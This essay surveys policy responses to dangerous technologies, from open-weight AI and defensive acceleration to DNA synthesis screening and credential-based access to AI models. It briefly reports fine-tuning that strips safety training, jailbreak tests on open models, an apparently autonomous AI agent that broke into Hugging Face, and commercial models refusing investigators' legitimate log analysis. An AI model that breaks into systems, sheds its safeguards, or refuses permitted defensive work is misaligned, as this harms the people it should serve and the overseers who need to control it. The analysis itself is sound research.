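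He argues that a free society improves the odds by working on many things at once. Suppose 100 inventions remain, including a weapon and its antidote, and they arrive in random order. If they arrive one at a time, the weapon comes first half the time. If they arrive in batches of ten, the two sometimes come together, and the chance that the weapon comes first falls to 45 per cent. With batches of fifty, it falls to 25 per cent. Working on many things at once therefore helps only a little unless a large share of the remaining inventions arrives together.

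Faster research should help too. If an antidote takes ten years longer to discover than the weapon, doubling the pace of research cuts the dangerous interval to five years. But faster research also brings the weapon sooner, and factories and clinical trials may not speed up as much as laboratories. An attacker may need only one working sample, while defenders have to vaccinate a great many people.

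Tabarrok doubts that governments could do better by choosing which technologies to delay. A clumsy rule may delay defences as well as weapons, and rules mostly restrain the people who obey them. If governments banned laser enrichment of uranium, companies such as GE and Hitachi would stop developing it for power stations, but North Korea or Iran might carry on. He understates the case for a ban, though, because a civilian industry would also train engineers, support suppliers and give a weapons programme more to steal.

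He also objects that a world surveillance state would be dangerous even if it pursued the right goal. To prevent catastrophe for centuries, it would have to stay in power that long, and so suppress dissent. He guesses that at least 15 per cent of humanity would strongly resent it, and killing that many people would meet Bostrom's definition of devastation. The rulers would also have a motive to stop harmless inventions, because new industries create new rivals. And they would want the most dangerous technologies for themselves. Bostrom's own sketch includes AI surveillance of everybody and, possibly, a retained nuclear arsenal.

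Perhaps his best point is that a government able to solve a problem may still not solve it. States subsidize fossil fuels and car travel inside their own borders, where no foreign rival forces them to, because organized groups benefit and the cost falls on everyone else. A world state would face the same pressures with fewer outside checks. But these are failures of ordinary policy, and governments have been much more careful with nuclear weapons.

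Tabarrok would accept somewhat stricter international policing of a few dangerous technologies. He thinks it could bring real gains, and he notes that agreements and monitoring have restrained nuclear weapons. But he rejects both a global authority with power over everyone and broad state control over which research may go ahead.

### The case for open-weight AI

The biggest current debate about dispersing a capability is over open-weight AI. According to NDTV's *The Great AI Rift*, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed an open letter on 24 July 2026 urging the American government not to restrict such models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta then published an essay arguing that concentrating AI in a few companies is itself dangerous. Both camps have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that downloaded models run on, Meta makes its money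 from advertising, and the companies that keep their models closed sell access to them.

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open models without offering a supervised alternative may move the risk somewhere less visible rather than reduce it.

The paper's main concern is dependence on foreign companies. Only 39 countries host public cloud computing regions, and 30 of those offer the specialized chips that AI needs. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's capacity in large clusters of these chips, and China about 15 per cent. Most other countries cannot train an advanced model, but they can download a smaller one, run it on ordinary servers and adapt it to their own languages and laws. Without such models, they would have to send their data to a foreign company that could raise its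 prices or cut them off.

Businesses in rich countries depend on few suppliers too. Three providers account for roughly 88 per cent of American companies' use of AI through paid online interfaces, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). Its author works for an AI company, and the figure probably misses firms that run models on their own machines. Open models don't end this dependence, because many of the most popular come from China, where a proposal for new export controls has alarmed foreign users (Thorbecke, *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*). A government can stop the next version from being released, although it can't switch off copies already downloaded.

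Gomes argues that restrictions displace activity, citing a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organizations had banned. These figures show that people evade rules, but not that the rules increased the total risk, because they leave out everyone who obeyed the rules or tried to evade them and failed.

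Gomes also argues that safety training can be removed from closed models, a weakness usually blamed on open ones. Researchers removed it from both an open model and a closed OpenAI model, the latter through the company's own service, using as few as ten harmful examples at a cost of less than $0.20. Still, a company can inspect what customers submit and close their accounts, while nobody has that control over a person with a private copy.

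Gomes gives independent scrutiny less space in the paper and reports it as an argument that supporters make. Outside researchers who have a model's weights can study its inner workings without the developer's consent and repeat a test on exactly the same version. This scrutiny is only partial because open-weight developers usually keep their training data and code private, as the Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* explains. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* reports independent tests in which Chinese open models were far easier than American ones to prompt into breaking their safety rules. Even when testing finds a fault like this, a correction cannot reach every copy already in use.

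An example from July 2026 supports the argument that defenders should be able to act without permission. An AI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) describes the attack as fully autonomous. The company's investigators wanted to use AI to read the attack logs. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the leading commercial models refused because the logs were full of real attack commands and the providers' filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days and sent no stolen passwords or attacker data outside the company.

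The agent apparently came from an OpenAI test that had gone wrong, so *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter in favour of open models, argues that closed models both caused the attack and failed to help against it. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends that security teams test commercial models on real malicious files before an emergency and keep an open model in reserve. This is a single incident, and the obstacle was the filter, not the secrecy of the weights. A provider could approve known investigators in advance, but a small hospital or a foreign ministry might not be on the list when it needed help. However, a model that never refuses defenders will also help attackers.

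Gomes supports some regulation of open models. The paper accepts that access limits, licences, export controls and reporting duties can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities. It supports safety tests before release and legal liability for companies that distribute open models commercially. It also proposes three rules enforced through chips. Large training runs would leave a signed record, the most capable models would run only in approved installations that block unauthorized copying, and chips would have to check in at intervals or lose some of their capability. The rule against copying would plainly restrict how people deploy models, although Gomes says none of these rules would. A model that runs only in approved installations is also not open in the usual sense, so on the most dangerous systems the paper comes close to the position it criticizes. The Manhattan Institute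 likewise wants American companies to release open models on a regular schedule, but only after each model passes an independent risk evaluation.

### One cheap weapon with no defence

Dispersal fails if somebody discovers a cheap, devastating weapon against which no defence works. If 500 organizations each had an independent 1 per cent chance of stopping an attack, all of them would fail to stop it only 0.7 per cent of the time. But if each had no chance, adding more organizations would not help. Wide access would also put the weapon within reach of everyone who wanted to use it. A mistake might be permanent because, as Sam Altman of OpenAI said in 2025, nobody can take back model weights once they are out.

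Tabarrok's account of antidotes does not answer this, because it assumes that every danger has an antidote that arrives before the damage is done, and therefore that the weapon does not exist. Defensive acceleration, a programme to deliberately speed up protective technologies, could make the antidote arrive sooner, but only if somebody can build one. The case for letting defenders act without permission also assumes that a defence can be built.

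Hanson sees no trend toward mass-destruction weapons for individuals. This is a reason to think such a weapon unlikely, but it doesn't provide a plan for living with one. If one appeared, his advice against basing policy on extreme cases would have been a mistake.

Gomes's point about displacement applies whether or not the weapon exists. A ban that drives the most dangerous users out of sight may fail when it matters most. But that is a reason to improve the ban or offer a supervised alternative, not to publish the capability. The paper accepts limits on extreme capabilities, and these could cover such a weapon if somebody recognizes the danger before release.

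The warnings about central power would still apply if such a weapon were discovered, since a world government could still go mad, fall to a tyrant or provoke a war. The question is whether the government would remove more risk than it adds. Let *w* be the chance that such a weapon appears and causes devastation in a dispersed world, *e* the share of that risk which a central authority would remove, and *t* the chance that the authority itself causes a comparable disaster. Ignoring the small chance that both disasters happen, the authority reduces the total risk if *w* × *e* is greater than *t*. If *w* is 10 per cent and *e* is 80 per cent, the authority is worth having only if *t* is below 8 per cent. Nobody has reliable figures for any of the three, and people who estimate them differently can disagree completely about world government without either side reasoning incorrectly.

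The Foresight Institute proposes keeping power dispersed but giving up on dispersing the capability. Several powers would jointly watch for the weapon and restrain any member that abused the system. The plan allows that the weapon may be possible, but assumes that sensors could detect the preparations and that the powers would act in time. The institute concedes that the necessary surveillance would be appalling, and that whichever side finished its part of the system first might be tempted to use it against the others. It says it has "no simple answer" to that.

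## The case for developing defences first

Tabarrok expects faster research in general to produce antidotes in time. Other writers would rather choose the order in which technologies arrive. They want governments, companies and donors to spend now on vaccines, clean air, secure software and other protection, so that the world can already withstand a dangerous technology when it arrives. An attack would then do limited damage whoever launched it, and governments would have less reason to watch everyone.

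### Choosing what comes first

The principle of developing defences first is called differential technology development. It goes back to Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper on how humanity might die out, and originally applied mainly to technologies that raise or lower the risk of extinction.

In 2019 Bostrom argued that trying to develop defences first is worthwhile even if people will eventually invent everything possible, because protection may still arrive before the weapon, or soon enough afterwards for luck and temporary measures to prevent disaster in the meantime. He suggests including such choices in his urn metaphor by giving the balls textures that hint at their colours, and tying some together with elastic so that pulling one out drags others along.

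Scientists sometimes defend risky work by saying that somebody else would do it anyway. Bostrom replies that if their work made no difference to the date of a discovery, it would be a waste of time. Bringing the date forward by even a month could matter. Suppose a new weapon carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each month until a defence is ready. The total chance is about 21 per cent over a gap of 24 months and about 11 per cent over 12 months.

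In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues worked out the principle for people who fund and regulate research. When they announced the preprint, they said they knew of no earlier academic article that had tried to set it out comprehensively. They distinguish safety, defensive and substitute technologies, and their co-author Sandberg gives examples in a chapter of his own.

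A safety technology changes the risky technology itself. In the 1960s, the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that stop anyone without the code from arming them. The armed forces resented the locks, fitted them slowly and may have set the codes to all zeros. A defensive technology reduces the harm the risky one does without changing it. Sandberg's example is the seat belt. A vaccine is a clearer example, since it protects people from a virus but does nothing to the virus itself. A substitute technology provides the same benefit with less danger, as solar panels do when they replace coal.

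Someone who wants to kill will try to remove any lock on a dangerous technology and has no interest in a safer substitute, so protection against such a person has to come mostly from defensive technologies. Substitutes can still help by reducing the number of dangerous things in laboratories. For example, some researchers have proposed vaccines carried by a modified virus that spreads among wild animals. If a method without a virus did the same job, fewer people would need to learn how to make viruses spread.

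Anyone who wants to change the order of inventions has to predict what each one will do, and people have often predicted badly. Hiram Maxim claimed that his machine gun would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military use for it, and American engineers later used it to help design a stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when a technology develops gradually, or when the danger comes from its defining feature, as in research that deliberately makes a pathogen more transmissible.

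There is better evidence that sustained investment can speed up a chosen technology. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 per cent with each doubling of the total number sold. But solar panels sell every year, whereas a defence against a pandemic that has not happened yet may have hardly any buyers.

Speeding up protection also needs much less agreement than delaying a danger. If ten funders each have a 20 per cent chance of recognizing that a vaccine project is worthwhile, the chance that at least one pays for it is 89 per cent. The chance is the same that at least one of ten laboratories goes ahead with a dangerous experiment, if each has a 20 per cent chance of mistaking it for a safe one. Sandberg uses this comparison to argue for putting more effort into speeding up protection. Needing less agreement is probably the approach's greatest attraction among rival powers, because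 one country can develop a vaccine without anybody's permission, while a delay lasts only until the least careful power breaks it.

The academic claims are fairly modest. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024), the peer-reviewed version, concludes that people can sometimes foresee a technology's effects and sometimes change its timing. A revised preprint describes the approach as one way to find policy options, not a replacement for broader governance of innovation.

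### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a more political case for developing defences first. He proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in a 2023 essay and developed it in *d/acc: one year later* (2025). He wants people to build technologies that favour defence over attack in biology, computing, physical security and public information, and to choose ones that do not give central authorities more power.

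Buterin thinks these two aims depend on each other. When defence is easy, a small community can refuse to obey a stronger neighbour and still be safe, so power stays divided. If defence is hard, nobody is safe alone, and he expects a war of all against all followed by the rule of the strongest, who can offer protection and then stay in charge for good.

His models are democratic Switzerland and Zomia, the highlands of South-East Asia where many peoples long lived outside any state. He contrasts them with feudal Europe, where castles also made defence easy, but only for the lords who owned them. Easy defence therefore protects liberty only if ordinary people can have it. The two mountain regions illustrate his theory but hardly test it, since he doesn't look for places where defence was easy and government was harsh anyway.

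Buterin explains the programme partly by describing what goes wrong when people drop one of its elements. Some supporters of decentralized AI, for example, care little about defence. He says they may prevent a dictatorship by the group they fear, but where attack is easier than defence, they leave a constant risk of catastrophe or of a self-appointed protector who never gives up power.

Others want defence but would leave it to a central authority, as in Bostrom's Panopticon. Buterin objects that central authorities are often the source of the danger. He points to Covid, where research funded by major governments may have caused the pandemic, the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and compulsory measures provoked a political backlash. The origin of the virus is still in dispute. Covid is also evidence against his view, because governments funded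 much of the rapid development of vaccines.

A third group wants to protect people by slowing technology down. Buterin thinks the lost growth would be very costly, and that whoever cheated most would get ahead. He concedes that restraint can work for a time, as it has so far in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons.

Buterin says less about defences that encourage their owners to attack. A country with a reliable missile shield could strike first without fearing retaliation, which is another form of Bostrom's safe first strike. The online essay *Beyond Defensive Technology* asks whether there could be technologies that work only when used for defence. Vaccines come close, although a state that secretly vaccinated its own army could then release the disease. Publishing the vaccine's recipe, as Buterin favours, would remove most of that advantage.

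Defences are also difficult to fund. Clean air in a railway station protects everyone who passes through, including people who contributed nothing, and a project without central control loses many ways of charging its users. Nielsen (2024) describes the larger task as aligning a liberal society's values and institutions, including the market, with differential technology development. Buterin hopes for better ways of funding public goods, although he admits that quadratic funding, which he helped to design, quickly became a popularity contest. Some defences have ordinary uses that help pay for them. Solar panels and batteries, for example, keep a town running when the grid fails and supply cheap electricity the rest of the time.

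### A pandemic in numbers

Buterin imagines a new virus in 2042. The day after scientists identify its genetic sequence, people can update pocket testers to detect it in the air, and within weeks instructions should be available for a vaccine that any modern medical facility could make. Most people take no action and rely on filtered air. About 60 per cent put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive. The outbreak ends within two months without anyone having to track individuals.

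This story is fictional and the pocket tester does not exist, but arithmetic shows that several partial measures can together reduce transmission as much as one very strong one. If each case infects *R* others, and each of *n* independent measures cuts transmission by a share *e*, each case will infect *R* × (1 − *e*)^*n* others. The outbreak shrinks once that number falls below one. The table takes *R* = 3 and *e* = 30 per cent, and starts from 1,000 cases. Twelve rounds of infection would take about two months if each round took five days.

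| Measures in place | New infections per case | Cases in the twelfth round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 531 million |
| 1 | 2.10 | 7.4 million |
| 2 | 1.47 | 102,000 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 1,400 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 20 |

The fourth measure is no better than the first, yet it turns a slowly growing outbreak into one that dies out. The third does most of the work of keeping hospitals open. (The top row ignores immunity, which would slow the virus long before it reached half a billion new cases in five days.)

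The calculation assumes that everybody uses every measure and that each works equally well everywhere. If only half the population took part, and each measure therefore cut transmission by 15 per cent, four of them would leave about 1.57 new infections per case. If instead a third of infections happened at home and none of the measures worked there, there would be about 1.48. People who ignore one measure may also ignore the others and spend their time with each other, which would keep the virus spreading among them. People may also take fewer precautions as cases fall.

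The virus could also be more contagious. If each case infected 15 others, as in an outbreak of measles among people with no immunity, stopping it would take eight such measures. An attacker who released a virus in many cities at once would raise the initial number of cases, but not the number of people each case infects. The same defences would work, although more people would die before the outbreak ended.

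### What exists so far

Wastewater monitoring has probably spread furthest of the defences in Buterin's story. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention set up the American national system in 2020, and it grew to more than a thousand sampling sites serving over a third of the population. When Jordan Peccia and colleagues at Yale tested sewage sludge in New Haven in the spring of 2020, virus levels in the sludge ran one to four days ahead of hospital admissions and six to eight days ahead of reported test results. If cases triple every five days, acting a week sooner means facing fewer than a quarter as many cases.

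In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage, and the authorities offered an extra vaccine dose to every child in the city aged one to nine before anyone there was known to have been paralysed by the virus. They could do this only because a test and a vaccine for polio already existed. Most routine monitoring is designed to detect known germs, and would need much broader genetic sequencing to catch a new one.

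The evidence that clean indoor air reduces infection is further along than its use in buildings. Giorgio Buonanno and colleagues compared more than 10,000 Italian classrooms during the Covid pandemic, of which 316 had mechanical ventilation. Pupils in the best-ventilated rooms had at least an 80 per cent lower risk of infection than those in rooms that relied on windows. The study was not randomized, however, so the schools with better ventilation may have differed in other ways. A small randomized trial of air purifiers in Australian care homes found no clear reduction in respiratory infections among all the residents enrolled. In 2023 the engineering society ASHRAE published an American standard for controlling infectious aerosols in buildings, but it is voluntary unless a building code adopts it. Buterin himself reported only "growing recognition" of the value of healthy indoor air.

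Stocks of protective equipment have risen and fallen with public alarm. In early 2020 the American national stockpile held about 12 million N95 respirators, though officials thought a severe pandemic might require 3.5 billion masks in a year. By January 2022 it held about 750 million, and the government gave 400 million of them to the public.

The best-known mask trial found a much smaller effect than 30 per cent. Jason Abaluck and colleagues studied 600 villages in Bangladesh, comparing those where they promoted masks with similar villages where they did not. Mask-wearing rose from 13 to 42 per cent, and symptomatic infections fell by about 9 per cent. It would take twelve measures that each cut transmission by 9 per cent to stop a virus with *R* = 3. The trial understates what good masks could do, because most people in the villages still went without and many of the masks were cloth. But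 it is a realistic measure of what a public campaign achieved, and Buterin's story depends on campaigns doing much better. Filtered air has the advantage of not relying on people to wear masks.

### Adaptation buffers

Buterin says the best criticism of his first essay came from people worried about AI. They told him that building all these defences might take decades, while a dangerous AI system might be only a few years away.

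In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, proposes making use of "adaptation buffers", the time between a capability's first appearance in the most advanced systems and its wide availability. She is responding to a common argument that AI will soon make it much easier to hack infrastructure or release new bioweapons, and that enough people would try. Toner doubts that the answer is to stop such AI from spreading. She calls using the buffers more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to prevent the spread permanently.

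*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that controlling which advanced AI systems exist and who has them gets harder as more developers can build them, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones. It recommends supplementing control with measures that reduce the harm from any given level of spread. The comparison with nuclear weapons supports this, because nonproliferation was enormously costly even though bombs depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that governments could guard, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out.

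A buffer is useful only if defences are in place before it runs out. Somebody must first test the most advanced systems, notice the dangerous capability and warn the people who can respond. Those people need early access to the system so they can find weaknesses before attackers do. They must then design a defence, test it and get it to the hospitals, water companies and small countries that usually receive new protection last. Meanwhile, the company that built the system must keep it from leaking, so even this strategy requires some temporary restrictions.

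Buterin guesses that whatever takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later. Five years is plenty of time to fix most software, although some hospitals run old machines for longer than that. It might also be enough for vaccines, since the first Covid vaccines were authorized about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, and roughly half the world's people had received a full course by the end of the second year. But five years is far too short to replace the ventilation in most of the world's buildings. If the gap is one year instead of five, even a vaccine developed as fast as those for Covid would reach most people too late.

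The slow work therefore has to begin before anyone sees the dangerous capability, which means defenders again have to guess what to prepare for. Toner's approach is convincing for dangers people can already name, such as flaws in widely used software or an engineered respiratory virus, but weaker for surprises. It also fails if the first developer is a government that keeps its discovery secret, because the buffer may end before defenders know it has begun. If the buffer ends before the defence is ready, governments will face the original choice between open access and close policing, with less time to decide carefully.

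### Weapons with no affordable defence

Bostrom's reservation about differential technology development is that some weapons may stay much easier to build than any protection against them, even once technology has advanced about as far as it can. He suspects this may be true of nuclear weapons. If it is, and if anybody could set one off, the world would be permanently vulnerable.

Defences could also work before an explosion, by detecting the preparations for it. Bostrom's list of technologies worth speeding up includes better ways to detect secret weapons programmes, and such sensors could protect a city that no shield could. But they lack an advantage of vaccines, which protect people even when nobody knows who the attacker is. With sensors, somebody has to find the attacker and act on the information. If a weapon could be made from glass, metal and a battery, the sensors would have to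 be almost everywhere.

Delay also has value, because people are safe from the weapon until it exists. But if no defence is coming, delay doesn't make disaster less likely in the end unless people use the time to build institutions that can contain the weapon. Buterin accepts that defence may need help of this kind. For fast-moving AI, he would support what he calls stopgaps: legal liability and, if that proved too weak, a temporary cut in the world's computing power.

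His political theory makes Bostrom's objection more serious. If free institutions flourish when defence is easy and give way to rule by the strongest when it is hard, a cheap weapon that nobody could defend against would threaten them even if nobody built a Panopticon. Sandberg is more cautious about what defence can achieve. He cites the Mohists of ancient China, who tried to make aggressive war impractical by teaching threatened cities to withstand sieges, but says this was unlikely to abolish war.

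### Covering every threat

Even where defences exist, defenders have to cover every gap, because an attacker needs to find only one. Suppose a skilled group could make any of 100 pathogens, and a vaccine stockpile against each costs $1 billion. Full protection would cost $100 billion. The group would spend perhaps $1 million, and it could wait to see which pathogen the defenders leave out.

The ratio of 100,000 to one is the wrong comparison when the attackers are few and poor, because the world can outspend a terrorist group by an enormous margin. Even if the stockpiles had to be renewed every year, $100 billion would be less than a tenth of one per cent of world GDP. The world cannot outspend a rival great power in the same way, because that power can afford to keep adding weapons as long as each costs less than the defence against it.

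It also matters whether an attack uses up the defence. An interceptor missile can destroy at most one incoming missile, so an attacker who doubles the number of missiles forces the defender to buy at least twice as many interceptors. An air filter, by contrast, keeps working through one outbreak after another, so the cost of filtering air depends on the number of rooms and hardly at all on the number of attackers.

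The best reply to the objection is therefore to build defences that work against many threats at once. Air filters and good masks remove airborne viruses whether or not anyone has identified them. Sandberg recommends vaccines that protect against a whole class of pathogens, particularly the classes that researchers are deliberately making more dangerous. In computing, Buterin favours formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program does what its designers specified, which can rule out whole families of attack without anyone foreseeing each one. He notes that an AI trying to take over the world would probably hack computers, create a plague or manipulate people, and the defences against these would also work against human attackers.

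None of these defences covers everything. Air filters do nothing against a wheat disease, and a proof that a program works as specified does not stop an employee from selling a password. Attackers will look for the gaps. Still, broad defences can leave them with only weapons that take more people and time to prepare, which gives the police a better chance of finding the attackers.

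## The case for licensing and graded access

Someone making a weapon that takes months and special supplies usually has to get something from somebody else. Supporters of licensing want the supplier to check what the customer is asking for and whether the customer has a good reason to want it, so that nobody has to watch what the customer does at home. If this works, governments can supervise a few kinds of transaction and leave the rest of life unmonitored.

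### Which capabilities have a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a step that only a few suppliers control and that no one can skip in acquiring a capability. Uranium enrichment is the best example. Enrichment plants are large and expensive, and very few people have a legitimate use for enriched uranium.

Synthetic DNA has a weaker chokepoint. Biologists have long ordered it from specialist companies, but some now own benchtop machines that make it in their own laboratories. An AI model has a chokepoint as long as it stays on its developer's computers and customers send it requests over the internet. Published knowledge and widely copied software have no chokepoint, because anyone who has a copy can pass one on.

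Many dangerous capabilities depend on both something that can be controlled and something that cannot. The genetic sequences of many viruses have been public for years, and licensing cannot make them secret again. But somebody still has to turn a sequence into DNA and the DNA into a working virus, so controls on materials can partly make up for the lack of control on knowledge. Cyber attacks require no special materials, because a program that breaks into computers runs on an ordinary computer. A hosted AI model may therefore be one of several chokepoints for biological weapons and the only one for some kinds of hacking.

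A chokepoint is also useless if the supplier can't tell dangerous customers from harmless ones. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" story, every bomb needs a battery, but battery sellers couldn't identify the bomb makers because people also buy batteries for torches.

American AI policy shows how a government can regulate at the wrong point. In 2023 President Biden ordered special oversight of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and export controls restricted the most powerful chips. Regulators like to target computing power because they can count it and because chips pass through ports. But it is a poor measure of danger, as *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues. Ukraine's armed forces use models about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on hardware roughly one-fourteenth as powerful as a leading Nvidia chip. Chinese companies trained advanced models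 on chips that complied with the export controls. Gupta and Reddie instead propose testing what each system can do and continually updating the thresholds based on the results.

Their examples come mostly from battlefield targeting, so they don't establish that a small model could help an amateur start a pandemic. They do give good reason not to rely on an input that is only correlated with danger. A DNA order is better in this respect because the supplier can examine the thing that would do the harm.

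### From order to delivery

In 2002 scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how that experiment led private organizations to start looking for ways to prevent misuse. By the mid-2000s these organizations had written screening software that companies could choose to use.

A customer first sends a supplier the DNA sequence as a text file. Software compares it with a list of "sequences of concern", stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If nothing matches, the supplier makes the DNA. If there is a match, Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, explains in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that the supplier looks into the customer, their institution and the intended use before deciding. A vaccine laboratory at a well-known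 university would probably get its order after a few questions. The supplier should refuse a stranger with no laboratory and no explanation, and may also refer the case to the authorities.

The supplier keeps a record whether or not it fills the order. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from ASPR, the US federal office for health emergencies, describes guidance that everyone who passes on a sequence of concern should verify the recipient and record the transfer. After an attack or an accident, investigators could use these records to trace the material back to an order. Knowing this may deter people who hope to escape punishment.

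False alarms in DNA screening do much less harm than they would in Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon. An innocent customer usually faces a delayed parcel and some paperwork, and people who never order DNA notice nothing. Screening still costs money, and Gammack says companies sometimes have to turn business away.

The technical weakness of DNA screening is that most software recognizes dangerous sequences by their resemblance to known ones. AI can help design sequences that look less like anything in nature, which is useful for drug development but makes matching less reliable. American officials planned to move in October 2026 to a standard based on what a sequence does. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reports that eleven days before the deadline, the government still had not issued guidance on how companies should apply it. Function is the better test in principle,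 but biologists often cannot tell what an unfamiliar sequence will do from the sequence alone.

### Binding rules and voluntary ones

The United States has the firmest rules of the three jurisdictions, though they bind only part of the market. In 2024 it made screening a condition of federal research money, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced that framework with a stricter policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, sets out the new duties in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

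Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of genetic code), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards and test the screening systems by making realistic attempts to evade them. Benchtop machines must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline work. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

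Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals have no such duty. A supplier with both kinds of customer may screen everyone for simplicity, but one that sells only to private customers can continue as before. A later president could also change the policy without asking Congress. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026. It would direct the Commerce Department to require gene synthesis providers generally to carry out screening. NTI wants Congress to merge it with a similar House bill early in its next term.

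In Britain, screening is voluntary. The government published guidance in 2024, and The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reports that ministers are considering a law that would make suppliers check their customers and report suspicious requests. The European Union also had no binding rule in force by mid-2026. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act includes new biosecurity safeguards, but Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap* describes the main regulation as still awaiting formal scrutiny in the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. The Council had agreed a position on a companion directive, but it covers genetically modified microorganisms and organ processing, according to The Brussels Times' *EU nations adopt stance on biotech law overhaul*.

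American rules could still have effects abroad, because foreign suppliers must meet American standards to sell to American researchers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks that access to the American market may therefore spread screening faster than diplomacy would. But this gives the United States no leverage over suppliers that serve only their home markets, and a determined buyer would look for one of those.

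*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays biologists' reactions to the new policy from the journal *Science*. They mostly welcomed it as a real but partial step. Drew Endy of Stanford saw the move from voluntary to verified screening as progress. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy applies only in the United States and only to new equipment, and that there are other ways to alter a pathogen. She also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

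### How good is good enough?

Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, has published targets for 2030. More than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) add in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that honest customers should still get their material cheaply and easily.

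If 80 per cent of suppliers screen and 90 per cent of those do it well, 72 per cent would stop a dangerous order. An attacker who picked a supplier at random would have a 28 per cent chance of getting through, but one who knew which suppliers were careless would have a chance close to 100 per cent. The targets therefore also call for enough secrecy to keep attackers from finding out which suppliers those are. This secrecy conflicts with the need of customers, journalists and foreign governments to know whether the system works.

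Screening that stops 72 per cent of attempts would be far too weak as the only protection against a pathogen that could kill billions, but it would be one obstacle among several. If each refusal leads to a report, the police may also find an attacker after one failed attempt, so screening could prevent more attacks than its success rate suggests.

### A few closely watched suppliers

Bostrom would go further than the American policy. He proposes that governments could have a small number of closely monitored providers supply DNA as a service, instead of letting anybody buy a DNA synthesis machine. Governments could also discourage amateur genetic engineering through licensing, and limit access to some of the most advanced instruments and information.

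Concentrating orders in fewer companies makes the world safer by allowing better supervision. If each dangerous order still had the same chance of passing screening, the number of companies would make no difference. Inspectors can visit five companies often, test them constantly and examine every employee with access to the screening system, which they could hardly do with a hundred companies and thousands of privately owned machines. The owner of a machine in a private laboratory also has unlimited time to tamper with it.

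The service would make some research slower and probably more expensive. The few providers would learn a great deal about everybody's unpublished work, and a breakdown at one of them could stop thousands of projects. Competing powers would also dislike depending on each other's providers. China, for example, would not want its vaccine laboratories to need an American company's permission. Each large power would therefore probably insist on at least one provider of its own. There might then be a few providers in each of many countries instead of a few worldwide, but they would still be much easier to watch than a machine in every laboratory.

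### Graded access to AI models

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, applies the same idea to hosted AI models. He starts from the problem that many requests are neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous. For example, a vaccine researcher might ask which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognize, but so might someone who intends harm. A filter based only on the text of the request can't reliably distinguish the two. Refusing such requests obstructs the researcher, while answering them lets an attacker break a forbidden question into several innocent-looking ones.

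Wybitul therefore wants access to depend on who is asking. Experts would first sort knowledge into categories by field and risk. In his biology example, basic knowledge is open to everyone, laboratory protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require proof of identity, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. When the model begins an answer in a restricted category, the system checks whether the user has the right credential. If not, it can refuse and name the credential needed. In doubtful cases, it can answer but keep a fuller log and send the exchange for review. Repeated violations can lead to tighter limits.

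An identity check costs less than $2 per user, and most people would rarely need one. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 per cent of requests to an AI model. But this is an average over all users, and a virologist might face the check every day.

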